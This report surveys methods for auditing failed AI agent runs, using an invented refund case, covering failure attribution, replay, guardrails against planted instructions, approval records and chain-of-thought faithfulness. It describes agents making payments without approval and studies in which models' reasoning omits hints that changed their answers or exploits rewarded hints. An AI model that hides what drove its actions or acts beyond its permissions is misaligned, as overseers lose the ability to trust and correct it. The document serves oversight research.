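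The most useful part of the study for an auditor concerns records that fit two different origins equally well. The right answer is then that the evidence is insufficient. If such a record contained little information, none of the models named an origin. If it was detailed, several did so anyway:

| Model | Found the origin in full traces | Named one origin although two fitted | Same, when told to rule out alternatives |
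|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 44.4% | 13.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90.3% | 87.5% | 38.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 33.8% | 100% | 100% |

All the models were allowed to decline, but an auditor still can't take a definite answer as a sign that the record supports it. Asking a model to rule out other origins helps with some models, but it also made GPT-5.6 Sol decline more of the cases that did have a clear origin, 34% instead of 24.3%.

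### What links between steps add

The DeFA experiments by Deng and colleagues test whether the links in a decision graph help to find the error. DeFA works from a finished trace in four stages:

1. It links the steps. Rules match tool requests with results and assigned tasks with their execution, and a language model adds links where a later step uses earlier content.
2. It lists suspicious steps. The model reads a long run in segments, each with summaries of the other segments.
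3. It traces each suspicious step back to its sources and forward to its effects, which produces a second graph of how errors spread.
4. It chooses the decisive error. The model considers whether a correct alternative was possible at each candidate step, and whether it would have rescued the run.

On Who&When, DeFA with the model GLM-5.2 found the exact step in 52.7% of runs. Deng and colleagues then removed parts of the method:

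| Version of DeFA | Exact step |
|---|---|
| Complete | 52.7% |
| Without the first graph | 42.4% |
| Both graphs built, but the links of the second hidden at the final choice | 40.2% |
| Without either graph | 36.4% |

The version with hidden links is the most informative. At the final choice, the model had the same candidate steps and the same evidence about each, but no information about how the errors spread. It found 23 fewer of the 184 decisive steps. This is good evidence that links help, although the model also lost the written explanations that came with them. The experiment doesn't test a graph that contains only recorded links, such as those the shop gets by matching call IDs. DeFA's most useful links depend on a model's reading of the run, and Deng and colleagues acknowledge that missing or wrong links can mislead it. In the longest runs, with 33 to 130 steps, DeFA found the error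 only 17.2% of the time.

Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues get links from attention weights instead, so their method, SOAP, combines ideas from both instruments in this report's title. An open model reads the run, and SOAP gives each step t a score S(t) for how far it departs from the patterns common in other failed runs. A step then gets extra points if suspicious later steps pay attention to it:

```
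new score(i) = S(i) + γ × weighted average of S(t) over all later steps t

weight of step t = share of its attention that goes to step i
γ = a setting between 0 and 1
```

Suppose the search at step 3 of the refund run has a score of 2, the refund request at step 6 has 3, and the reply at step 8 has 1. Step 6 gives 70% of its attention to step 3. Step 8 gives 20% to step 3 and 50% to step 6. These numbers are invented, and the example ignores the other steps. The average for step 3 is (0.7 × 3 + 0.2 × 1) / 0.9, or about 2.6, so with γ = 1 its new score is 4.6. The new score for step 6 is 3 + 1 = 4. The search now ranks first, although the refund request had the higher score at first.

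If the agent runs on a closed commercial model, the attention weights have to come from a different model. Those weights reflect how the second model relates the steps, not what influenced the agent. An auditor could use SOAP to choose which steps to read, but not as evidence that the policy page affected the refund.

### The scores from autumn 2026

New methods appeared almost monthly in the autumn of 2026. Newer models also did better with plain prompting. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked several recent models to find the faulty step. The table shows the best exact-step results on the two parts of Who&When, whose runs average about 9 and 29 steps.

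| Study | Approach | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bi and colleagues | AgentScope, which checks a graph of the run for ten types of failure | 38.1% | 25.9% |
| Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues | SOAP | 47.6% | 34.5% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Plain prompting | 52.4% (GPT-5.6 Terra) | 39.3% (Opus 4.8) |
| Deng and colleagues | DeFA | 52.7% over both parts | |

The studies used different models, and some used only part of the benchmark, so the table can't be used to rank the methods. The percentages in the plain-prompting study are consistent with test sets of 63 short runs and 28 long ones, in which case one long run changes the long-run result by 3.6 points. But the table suggests that a company should try a strong model with a simple prompt before it buys or builds anything more elaborate.

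AgentScope's headline figure is much higher, at 77.78%, because it counts any answer within three steps of the right one as correct. That range can cover seven steps of a nine-step run. In the refund run, answering step 5, the harmless order lookup, would count as correct whether the error was at step 3 or step 6. GPT-5.1 reached 79.37% with the same tolerance when Bi and colleagues gave it the whole run in one prompt.

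Scores can also be high because the errors were planted. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small program to rank steps by the words and word fragments in them. It found the exact faulty step in 90.86% of 6,257 runs where researchers had planted an error, but in only 27.06% of TraceElephant's natural failures. DeFA had a smaller gap, scoring 80.3% on a sample of the runs with planted errors and 52.7% on Who&When.

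The gap may exist because inserted errors leave marks in the text's form that natural mistakes lack. When Duan and colleagues masked the content words in the runs with inserted errors, their program still found 86.75% of the errors.

An auditor may also face software unlike anything in the training data. When Duan and colleagues trained their program on seven agent frameworks and tested it on the eighth, repeating this for each framework, it found the exact step in 49.03% of runs. Always choosing the last step would have scored 49.38%. If every framework counts equally, the program scores 54.97% and the last-step rule 29.09%, because the last step is usually right in some frameworks and rarely in others. Either way, a company should test such a tool on failures from its own software.

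A method that often misses the exact step can still save work. On 126 runs from Who&When, the first choice of Duan and colleagues' program was right 37.46% of the time, but the right step was among its top three 77.78% of the time. Even by this measure its advantage is moderate, since a keyword search reached 65.87%. Deng and colleagues fed DeFA's diagnoses into a system that revises an agent's written instructions. Accuracy on 100 spreadsheet tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than when the system used its own analysis of failures. An auditor who has to say which component or supplier was at fault needs stronger evidence than an engineer, who can try a suggested repair and drop it if it doesn't help.

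### Replay: change one step and run on

Replay can provide that evidence. The auditor reruns the application up to a suspected step, corrects that step and lets the agent continue. *CausalFlow* (2026) applies this to mathematics, programming, web search and medical browsing. It changes individual steps, reruns everything that follows, and keeps small repairs that turn a failed run into a successful one. Its main finding is that many failures can be repaired without regenerating the whole run.

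The replay test on TraceElephant is more limited. A model first proposes up to three candidate steps and predicts what a correct output would have been. The software reruns the task, changes the input of the candidate step to steer the agent away from the mistake, and observes only the next three steps. Chen and colleagues chose this short window because many runs fail even after a correction and random differences build up as a run continues. The test can therefore support the claim that a step caused a local problem, but not that correcting it would have made the run succeed.

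Replay raised exact-step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about six more of the 220 runs. Without the correct answer to the task, accuracy rose only from 26.1% to 27.6%. This is a weak result for replay as a way to search for errors, partly because replay can only check steps that the model has already proposed. The result doesn't count against using replay to decide between two specific explanations.

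To make this choice, the shop could rerun the agent from step 6 with the original context, then with the current policy page in place of the old one. It would first have to replace the payment system with a harmless copy, or the test would send the customer more money. If the agent makes the refund without approval in 16 of 20 reruns with the old page and in 1 of 20 with the current one, the shop should repair its index. If the agent still does so in 15 of 20 reruns with the current page, it isn't following the limit, and removing the old page would not solve the problem.

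The reruns with the original context are essential because a model's output varies, so one successful run after a correction may be luck. Replay can also show the agent reaching the same result by another route, which removing the page and scoring refund(180) again cannot. For example, the agent might ask a manager for approval, get no reply and issue the refund anyway. The shop would miss this if it stopped the replay after one call. The comparison doesn't require a rerun to reproduce the original output exactly.

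### A direct comparison with attribution

*From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compares attribution with trace review and concludes that attribution can't reliably diagnose failures in an agent's run. This is plausible, but the paper's experiments did not test token attribution inside an agent.

The researchers first used LIME and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, to explain a simple program that sorts job adverts into IT and other jobs. The rankings of important words stayed fairly stable when they altered the data slightly, with a correlation of 0.86. For the agents, they collected 50 runs of airline customer service and 33 runs of web research. They used GPT-5 to label whether the agent had broken each of six rules in each trace, such as keeping track of the current state or choosing suitable tools. They then trained a small statistical model to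 predict success in the airline runs from these labels, and applied SHAP to that model.

SHAP therefore scored how much each label contributed to a prediction of success, not how much a document or tool result influenced what the agent did. Chaduvula and colleagues say these scores can show which kinds of failure matter across many runs, but not what went wrong in a single run. Ablating the policy page at step 6 is a different test, and the study offers no evidence against it.

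The case for trace review is also weaker than it looks. Its main finding is that failures to keep track of the state were 2.7 times as common in failed airline runs as in successful ones. That ratio comes from rates of 52.6% and 19.4%, which match 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones. But the paper's summary table lists 22 failures and 28 successes, and no whole number of runs out of 22 gives 52.6%. Even if 19 and 31 are right, a gap this large in this direction would arise by chance in about one in 60 comparisons. The paper makes 12 comparisons, which makes it more likely that at least one would show such a gap by chance.

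Only two of the 33 web research runs succeeded. (The table gives the success rate as 17.39%, but 2 out of 33 is 6%.) Chaduvula and colleagues describe poor tool choice as decisive because it occurred only in failed runs. Their percentages imply that it occurred in 15 of the 31 failures. If poor tool choice were unrelated to success, there would still be a 29% chance that it occurred in neither of the two successful runs.

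The study also didn't compare GPT-5's labels with known errors, so it doesn't measure how often trace review finds the right step. TraceElephant and Who&When are much better evidence on that question.

The two instruments work best in sequence. The shop can use the trace to narrow eight steps down to the search and the refund request, then change the policy page to find out whether it affected the request. With token attribution alone, the shop would have to guess which of the agent's four model calls to examine.

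### People who read traces

Nearly all this research measures how well software finds the error, although a person usually signs the audit. *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (2026) reports that the trace of a failed coding agent often runs to hundreds of lines of nested tool calls, reasoning text and error messages, which even experienced developers find hard to follow and non-technical staff find nearly impossible. In the paper's preliminary experiments, a general chatbot's explanations of the trace varied in quality.

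*AgentStepper* (2026), which presents an interactive debugger for coding agents, includes a study with twelve participants, half of them computer science students and half PhD candidates in the field. They had to interpret what an agent had done in one run and use another run to find bugs in an agent's program. One bug prevented the agent from applying its changes to the code. These are realistic tasks for a developer, but the study doesn't show how well a compliance officer could investigate a disputed refund.

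A company could cheaply test whether decision graphs help its reviewers find errors. It could take 20 test runs with known errors, preferably ones that occurred naturally, and give half of its reviewers the plain trace and the other half the decision graph. It should count how many errors each group finds and how long they take. It should also include a few runs whose records don't contain enough evidence, to see whether the reviewers notice.

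## Does influence show that an action was permitted?

Suppose the shop has narrowed its search to the refund request and found, by replacing the policy page, that the page affected it. This shows what influenced the refund, but not whether the agent was allowed to make it. At least one safety tool relies on a version of the idea that an action is fine if the user's request drove it and suspect if some other text did.

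### Scoring a tool call

An analyst can score a tool call like any other output, by removing a source and measuring how much less likely the call becomes. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, do this for calls with serious consequences, such as sending a message or changing a file. CausalArmor is a guardrail, software that checks an agent's actions before they take effect. It looks for signs that an instruction planted in a document has taken over the agent. It scores the user's request and each tool result separately, then compares them:

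```
influence(X) = [ log p(call | C) − log p(call | C without X) ] / number of tokens in the call

margin = influence(user's request) − highest influence of any tool result
```

Dividing by the number of tokens makes long and short calls comparable. By default, CausalArmor treats a negative margin as a warning because its designers expect the user's request to have the most influence in ordinary runs.

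The refund run would fail this test even if nothing were wrong with it, because a careful support agent should depend heavily on the order record before it pays anyone. In the earlier invented figures, removing the customer's message lowered the log-probability of refund(180) by 1, and removing the order record lowered it by 5. If the call has five tokens, the influences are 0.2 and 1, so the margin is −0.8.

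Closed models often don't return the necessary log-probabilities, so CausalArmor uses a smaller open model to score the call. CausalArmor evaluates these substitutes by how well the guardrail works with them. That test is reasonable for screening many calls, but it only weakly supports a finding about what influenced a particular refund.

### What an investigator hopes to learn

*The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the appeal of such scores with an example in which a customer asks about a delayed delivery and immediately gets a refund. No step returns an error, and the customer is probably pleased. Attribution traces the refund to a note in the agent's memory that earlier refunds earned high ratings, which a business would want to know.

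In a small test of the method, Qian and colleagues constructed eight runs and asked five people to mark the sentences that had most likely led to the agent's action. The sentence that leave-one-out ranked first was one that all five people had marked in 81% of cases. For the researchers' own method, which also tests each sentence alone, the figure was 94%. Those percentages match 13 and 15 cases out of 16, a difference of two cases. The test also measures agreement with people, which Basu and Chakraborty found to be almost unrelated to faithfulness.

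In another run, an agent that oversees deliveries moved a parcel from the front door to the garage after the user reported a rainstorm. The agent's instructions called for this change. The highest scores went to memory entries for heavy rain and high risk. Stored memory therefore drove both this move and the unwanted refund, so an investigator who saw only the scores couldn't tell which action followed the rules.

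*AttriGuard* (2026) tries to build the difference between influence and permission into a definition. It classes a tool call as "observation-driven" if the call needed more influence from outside text than the user's task warrants. An analyst can measure the influence, but someone still has to decide how much the task warrants.

### The payment to Alice

The earlier example of the payment to Alice shows why that decision can't come from the score. A sound attribution method will give the banking tool's result a high score because the agent needs the account number from that tool to pay Alice, but the user chose her as the recipient.

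To measure how much this matters, Ahad and colleagues built 24 cases from four kinds of action: sending money, sending email, and adding someone to a calendar event or a Slack workspace. Two versions of each case had the same permission, action and intended effect, but the user supplied a required value, such as the account number, in one version and a legitimate tool supplied it in the other. A third version changed the action to one the user had not authorised, such as paying Mallory instead of Alice. CausalArmor's code was not available, so the researchers rebuilt its margin from the published description and calculated it with two scoring models.

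| | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases where moving the value to the tool lowered the margin | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average change in the margin from moving the value | −1.18 | −1.01 |
| Average difference between the unauthorised action and the authorised one that used the tool | −0.53 | −0.46 |
| Cases where moving the value had the larger effect | 23 of 24 | 14 of 24 |

A lower margin means that a payment looks more like an attack. Moving the account number, which is harmless, lowered the margin of a permitted payment in every case, and on average it had a larger effect than making the payment unauthorised. The results in the last row are less consistent, since with Gemma the harmless change had the larger effect in only 14 cases.

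The scores correctly reflected the account number's new location. With Llama, the influence of the user's request fell by 0.43 and that of the tool result rose by 0.75, which together account for the drop of 1.18. A further check traced 99.7% of Llama's shift and 96.4% of Gemma's to the account number. But where the number appeared had no bearing on whether the user had authorised the payment.

The refund run is an even clearer case, because the permission is not in the model's context. If the shop had lowered its limit the day after the refund instead of before it, the refund would have been allowed, but every influence score would be the same. The customer can also only ask for a refund, not authorise one. A large positive margin would show that the agent did what the customer wanted, which may be what the shop objects to.

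### Ordinary tasks, and the limits of constructed ones

The same pattern occurs in tasks not designed to produce it. Ahad and colleagues examined 29 consequential decisions from 25 harmless benchmark tasks. The user's request was the dominant influence in 75.0% of decisions when the user had supplied the necessary value, and in 16.7% when the agent had to get the value from a tool.

These percentages are based on very few decisions. The paper's breakdown lists eight of the first kind and eleven of the second, with ten more in between, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 16 to 94 percentage points. (The breakdown gives 2 of 11 for the tool cases, which is 18.2%, not 16.7%, but the discrepancy is too small to matter.) Runs by GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed differences in the same direction, at 83% against 44% and 62% against 40%, but both intervals include zero.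 The natural tasks are therefore evidence that the problem exists outside the laboratory, and the 24 matched cases are evidence for its cause, but neither set shows how often a company will meet the problem.

Another limit of the constructed cases is that the researchers wrote the unauthorised actions themselves and had the models score them, so no agent chose to pay Mallory. The scores could look different for a call that an agent really produced, which is what an auditor would examine. The procedure is still fairly realistic, because an auditor also scores a call that already exists.

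### What the score can still do

Unauthorised actions did score as more suspicious on average, and in 17 of the 24 cases with Llama and 23 with Gemma. The signal is therefore worth something. Its value depends on where an auditor sets the cutoff, which Ahad and colleagues tested on 48 authorised and 48 unauthorised calls drawn from the same cases:

| Cutoff | Scoring model | Authorised calls flagged | Unauthorised calls flagged |
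|---|---|---|---|
| Any negative margin | Llama | 30 of 48 | 36 of 48 |
| Any negative margin | Gemma | 35 of 48 | 44 of 48 |
| Strict enough to flag no authorised call | Llama | 0 of 48 | 12 of 48 |
| Strict enough to flag no authorised call | Gemma | 0 of 48 | 18 of 48 |

With the cutoff at zero, about 55% of the flagged calls were unauthorised, compared with half of all calls, so a flag gave the reviewer almost no information. Flags from the strict cutoffs were much more informative, but these cutoffs missed most of the unauthorised calls. The researchers also found the strict cutoffs after seeing the scores, so the cutoffs may do worse on new calls. A very low margin is a good reason to open a trace, but an ordinary margin doesn't show that an action was permitted.

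A company can usually check an action against written rules without calling a model, so it makes sense to do this for every action first and save attribution for the doubtful ones. Attribution is most useful where the rules have gaps. A €60 refund to someone who only asked where their parcel was would be within the shop's €100 limit, and a high attribution score for the memory of past ratings might be the only sign that something was wrong.

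### Each part of a call needs its own permission

A single score for a whole call also hides that different sources may determine different parts of it. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore labels each piece of context separately for the choice of tool and for each argument. If a user asks an agent to email a contract to Alice, an old address in the agent's memory is irrelevant to the choice to send an email, but the agent might use it instead of the correct one.

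They used 450 test tasks to measure whether models respect such differences. In one experiment, they added a sentence to the context and changed only its label, from a trusted source to an untrusted one. The new label changed the model's choice in 5.4% of cases when the sentence supported an incorrect action, and in 1.7% when it supported the correct one. Labelling competing sentences as untrusted evidently reduced their influence without removing it. These sentences still lowered the models' support for the correct answer, though only about half as much as when they were labelled as trusted.

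This influence can go unnoticed when the action is correct. In one task, the user authorised two bags for a flight, but an old preference was for four. The model Qwen3-4B chose two. When Liao and colleagues removed the user's current instruction, it chose four, and when they also removed the old preference, it chose two again. An auditor who checked only the original action would have found nothing wrong. The same pattern appeared in 2.4% of comparisons. The rate in real use could be quite different, because the researchers deliberately filled their tasks with competing text.

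For the refund, the labels might look like this:

| Part of the decision | What may settle it | What the auditor checks |
|---|---|---|
| Which order to refund | The customer's message | The order number matches the one the customer gave |
| The amount, €180 | The order record | The amount matches the price paid |
| Whether the agent may pay without approval | The refund policy in force | The limit on that day |
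| Whether to make an exception | A manager | An approval for this order and amount |

*Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (2026) stores such rules in a separate authorisation graph. For each argument, the graph specifies whether the value must appear in the user's own text, be copied from a named tool's result, or follow from that result in meaning. Software can check a copied value by matching text, but a model has to judge whether a value follows in meaning. People also find the labels difficult. When three outside annotators labelled part of the material from Liao and colleagues, their agreed labels matched the researchers' in only 78.9% of cases. The shop should write its table before a dispute, because afterwards each side could defend a different version.

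### Recording the permission, the rule and the approver

An ordinary trace of the refund has no fields for most of the items in the right-hand column. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, illustrate what is missing using an invented firm whose policy requires a person to approve every external email with an attachment. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation that a user gave in the chat window. The firm's authorisation server, a separate system that issues permissions, has no record of a permission for that recipient and attachment. They conclude that the email broke the policy if the server's log is complete. The confirmation shows only that someone using a particular account clicked a button, and the agent's own interface recorded the click.

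To apply the same standard, the shop would add four records to its decision graph:

| Record | Contents for the refund |
|---|---|
| Rule | Refund policy, version 2, limit €100, with the date it took effect |
| Permission check | refund(180) with the order number, the policy version used, the result "needs approval" and the time |
| Approval | The order, the highest amount allowed, any conditions and an expiry time |
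| Approver | The manager's account, and the source of the manager's authority |

The links would run as follows:

```
refund policy, version 2   ->  permission check
refund(180)                ->  permission check  ->  result: needs approval
manager                    ->  approval          ->  s7 refund tool
```

These records belong in the execution graph, because the evidence view leaves permissions out. PROV, the provenance standard, has a link for one party acting on behalf of another. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that following these links recovers the whole chain of delegation. The shop's chain might run from the agent to the support department and then to the finance director who set the limit.

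In the disputed run, the graph would contain the policy but no approval. If the approval log is complete for that day, the refund broke the rule. If part of the log is missing, the auditor can't tell whether it did, and should name the missing record. An approval for up to €150 would not permit the refund, because the refund was larger.

Some existing software records part of this. Open Policy Agent, an open-source program that checks requests against written rules, logs each decision with an ID, the revision of the rules, the rule applied, the input, the result and the time. The example in Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs* identifies the requester only by a network address, so the shop would have to add the people involved. *Faramesh* (2026) also stores the state of the system at the time of the decision, which would show, for example, whether the order had already been refunded.

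Logs from agent products can contain less detail. According to Anthropic's *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, the Cowork agent's logs record whether the user approved or rejected each tool action, or whether it started automatically under existing permissions. For the "tool_decision" event, Anthropic lists the tool's name, the decision, and whether a setting, a hook or the user made it. An auditor could learn from these fields how a call was approved, but not which version of which rule applied or what amount the user saw.

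### Approvals that did not control the action

Even a complete approval record doesn't prove that the software followed the reviewer's decision. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) replayed public workflows built with n8n, a task automation tool, once with the reviewer's answer set to "Approve" and once with "Reject". Of the 59 workflows they could compare, four carried out the action after a rejection. Three never read the reviewer's answer. The fourth followed its path for rejections, but that path saved the status as "Approved".

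Approvals can also go out of date. In another test, a user approved a bank transfer on condition that a certain reserve stayed in the account, but a different payment then used up the reserve. The agent framework Agno still made the transfer in all four approved runs. Conversely, after certain pauses, the framework CrewAI recorded approvals but did not carry out 336 of 672 approved actions.

The shop should therefore draw the link from an approval to a refund only if the payment software checked that approval, with its amount and conditions, just before paying. A timestamp showing that the approval came first is not enough. The shop can test the link by sending a €180 refund through a harmless copy of its system, having a manager reject it, and seeing whether the system still pays.

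## Do these records show how the model reasoned?

Suppose the trace of step 6 contains the sentence "The refund is under €200, so it needs no approval." How much an auditor can learn from this apparent reason for the refund depends on who wrote it and when, and the trace may not make either clear.

### Three kinds of text that look alike

The sentence may be reasoning text, which the model wrote before refund(180) and could rely on when it produced the call.

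It may instead be a summary of the reasoning text, supplied by the company that runs the model. The summary had no effect on the refund, and it may leave out or reword something that did.

It may instead be an explanation that somebody requested afterwards. Asking the agent the next day why it refunded €180 starts a new model call. Unless the application passes the earlier reasoning back, the model has only the visible trace and writes a plausible account of it, as any other reader could. Such accounts have some value, since in the test by Rezaee and colleagues the models' own explanations identified influential facts far better than random selection did. But they are new output, so the shop should record them under the date they were generated.

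A decision graph can easily mix the three kinds of text. Kim and colleagues copy any reasoning summaries in the Codex transcript into LEDGER, and its single category for assistant messages covers plans, updates, reasoning notes and answers. The shop should store three extra fields with any such text: its kind, the model that wrote it, and whether it existed before the action.

### What current Claude, GPT and Gemini models return

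Customers of the three largest American developers mostly get summaries, and only if they ask for them.

| Models | Full reasoning text | Summary | If the developer changes no settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 | Never in readable form | On request | A reasoning block with no text |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Never in readable form | On request | No summary |
| Gemini 4 | Google's guide offers only summaries | On request | No summary |

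Anthropic's current developer guide, *Thinking*, states that no setting returns Claude's raw reasoning, although *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on AI governance, describes one that does. A different model writes the summary, and the model that did the reasoning never receives it. The words "needs no approval" in the shop's trace could therefore be the summariser's. Anthropic states that summaries preserve the key ideas, but the shop can't check this because it has the original reasoning only in encrypted form.

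Some Claude models also write short progress updates between tool calls for the person watching the agent. When a developer turns summaries on, these updates arrive in the same format as summaries of reasoning, so the application can't tell them apart. A developer might instead instruct the model to set out its internal reasoning in its answer, but Anthropic warns that the API may refuse such a request on several current models.

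OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning of its hosted models, but it reports how many tokens the reasoning took. From a count of 3,000 tokens, the shop could tell that the model did a lot of work before the refund, but not what the work was.

Google calls its summaries "synthesized versions of the model's raw thoughts". The Portuguese edition of its guide, *Pensando*, which covers Gemini 4, says developers can inspect the whole thinking process in Google's Agent Studio, but then describes the panel that displays it as showing summarised steps. An auditor who receives a screenshot of that panel should treat it as a summary.

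Missing text is ambiguous too. Gemini sometimes answers without reasoning, so a trace with no summary may mean the model wrote no reasoning or the developer never asked for a summary. Claude's format is clearer because an empty block means the model reasoned and the API withheld the text, while a response with no block means the model skipped the reasoning.

The companies hide reasoning text partly to stop competitors from training their own models on it. For the same purpose, Anthropic and OpenAI now tie the encrypted reasoning to the conversation that produced it. This complicates the replay test, in which the shop replaces the old policy page with the current one and reruns step 6. The model's step 4 reasoning came after the page, so replacing the page changes the conversation that the reasoning is tied to. With Fable 5.2, the API then returns an error unless the developer agrees to drop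 the affected reasoning, according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*. OpenAI's API removes it from GPT-6.2 onwards. The rerun would therefore have both a new page and missing reasoning. To keep the comparison fair, the shop should also drop the step 4 reasoning from its reruns with the old page. Making a harmless edit to that page, such as adding a full stop, should cause the reasoning to be dropped in the same way.

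A company that needs the full text of a model's reasoning can run an open-weight model such as OpenAI's gpt-oss. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how software can return the model's raw reasoning and notes that OpenAI does not offer this for its hosted models.

### Planted hints

Even the full text may omit what influenced the answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues biased the prompts of multiple-choice questions, for instance by suggesting an answer or by giving worked examples in which the correct option was always "(A)". Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that these features influenced the models' answers without appearing in their written explanations.

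The most widely cited rates come from Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen, Benton and colleagues. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. The six types of hint included a suggestion from someone else, an answer hidden in the question's metadata and an answer visible in the code that would mark the test. When a model switched to the hinted answer, evidently because of the hint, the researchers checked whether its reasoning text mentioned the hint.

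When a hint in the prompt changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning text 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning texts that left the hint out were longer than those that mentioned it, so an auditor should not take length as a sign of candour. The researchers also trained models in settings that rewarded exploiting a hint. The models learned to do so, but in most of these settings their reasoning text mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

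Those two models date from early 2025. In March 2026, Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models from nine families. Each model answered 498 questions seven times, once without a hint and once with each of the six types of hint, for 41,832 runs in total. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about 29% of those that contained one.

| Study | Model | Influenced answers whose reasoning text mentioned the hint |
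|---|---|---|
| Chen, Benton and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% |
| Chen, Benton and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | 39% |
| Young | Seed-1.6-Flash (lowest of the 12) | 39.7% |
| Young | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale (highest of the 12) | 89.9% |

A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. The rate also varied by type of hint, and across all models it was only 35.5% for hints that appealed to consistency and 53.9% for those that encouraged the model to agree with somebody. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that the way a cue reaches the model also matters. This is relevant to agents because they receive text from users, tools and memory.

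These percentages are less precise than they look because they depend on a judgment about whether a text acknowledges a hint. When Young applied three automated methods of judging this to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For the hints that invited agreement, two of the methods gave the same verdict barely more often than chance (0.06 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

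Young's most relevant result for the shop is that about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, according to a keyword search, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. Young suggests that the models recognise the influence and "systematically suppress" it in their answers. The evidence doesn't establish this, since answers are shorter than the reasoning and nobody asked the models to list their influences. A keyword search also can't distinguish a model that relied on a hint from one that mentioned the hint and rejected it. The difference still matters in practice, because the commercial providers withhold the reasoning text, where acknowledgements were more common. The hint tests were run on open models, so they can't show whether the providers' summaries keep such acknowledgements.

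Young describes an earlier study in which Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 logic puzzles with helpful or harmful hints. Its responses mentioned 94.6% of the harmful hints and fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. If agents behave the same way, their reasoning text would probably omit the influence of the old policy page, because the model treated the page as helpful.

The rates determine how much an auditor can infer from silence. Suppose an auditor thinks there is an even chance that a note in the agent's memory influenced the refund, and the full reasoning text does not mention the note. If the model mentions real influences 25% of the time and never invents one, the chance that the note mattered is still

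```
(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1) = 43%
```

If the rate is 89.9% instead, the result is 9%. So the same silence is almost no evidence with one model and fairly good evidence with another. An auditor would need a rate for the model being audited, preferably measured for the same kind of influence.

According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (November 2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI each report some but use different methods. Google DeepMind has studied faithfulness in separate research but does not report such tests systematically in its safety reports. One outside group has tested 18 frontier models with the same method, so comparable figures are feasible.

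### When the reasoning text is still informative

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable view of reasoning text using different measures. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, they had a language model rate reasoning texts for legibility (whether a person can follow them) and coverage (whether they contain all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output). Several frontier models did well on both when working on difficult benchmarks.

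This is compatible with the poor results on hints. The agent might have issued the refund because its memory recorded high ratings after earlier refunds, but written, "The coat cost €180, it arrived torn, and the policy allows refunds up to €200." A reader could follow every step and reach the same decision, so the text would score high on both measures while omitting the actual influence. A high score shows that the text is a sufficient argument for the output. Emmons and colleagues present their measures as a complement to stress tests with models that deliberately evade monitoring, and *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) states the general point in its title.

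Monitorability is how well someone can detect a model's misbehaviour from the records it leaves. Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI studied it in *Monitoring Monitorability*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They gave different parts of a model's run to a monitor, a second model that looks for particular behaviour. Monitors that could read the reasoning text did better than those that saw only the actions, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Most of the frontier models they compared were fairly easy to monitor, though none was perfectly monitorable. Monitors also did better when someone asked the model a follow-up question and gave the monitor the reasoning text the model wrote before replying. Explanations requested afterwards may therefore be more useful if the auditor can also obtain the reasoning text written before them.

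Reasoning text should be most informative when the model needs it to do the task. A model that has to combine 12 documents will probably have to write down intermediate results, and leaving out an important one would make the task harder. The text before a long reconciliation of accounts therefore probably contains much of the work. Comparing €180 with €200 takes no written working, so the text before the refund could have played no part in the decision. An auditor with an open model can test this by cutting the reasoning text short or inserting a mistake and checking whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in a 2023 study and found that the effect varied a lot from task to task. Customers of current Claude models can't run the test, because they have no readable reasoning to edit and the API rejects requests where the developer has written the start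 of the model's reply.

In an audit, reasoning text is therefore more useful for raising suspicions than for ruling them out. If the agent wrote that the limit had fallen to €100 but nobody would notice, the shop has a strong lead. Without such a statement, the shop still has to test the alternative explanations.

### Two models, one set of scores

Attribution can find influences that the reasoning text leaves out. The hint tests rely on ablation, in which researchers compare the model's answers with and without a hint to see whether it mattered. But identifying which inputs mattered doesn't show what the model did with them.

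Imagine two models that could have handled the refund. The first checks whether the policy allows a refund, then whether the customer asked for one. The second sets out to give the customer what they want, then looks for a passage that allows it. In a simplified version of the case, with new invented figures, both models need the customer's message and the policy page before they will make the call:

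| Context | Log-probability of refund(180), first model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Message and policy page | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Policy page only | −3.2 | −3.2 |
| Message only | −3.2 | −3.2 |
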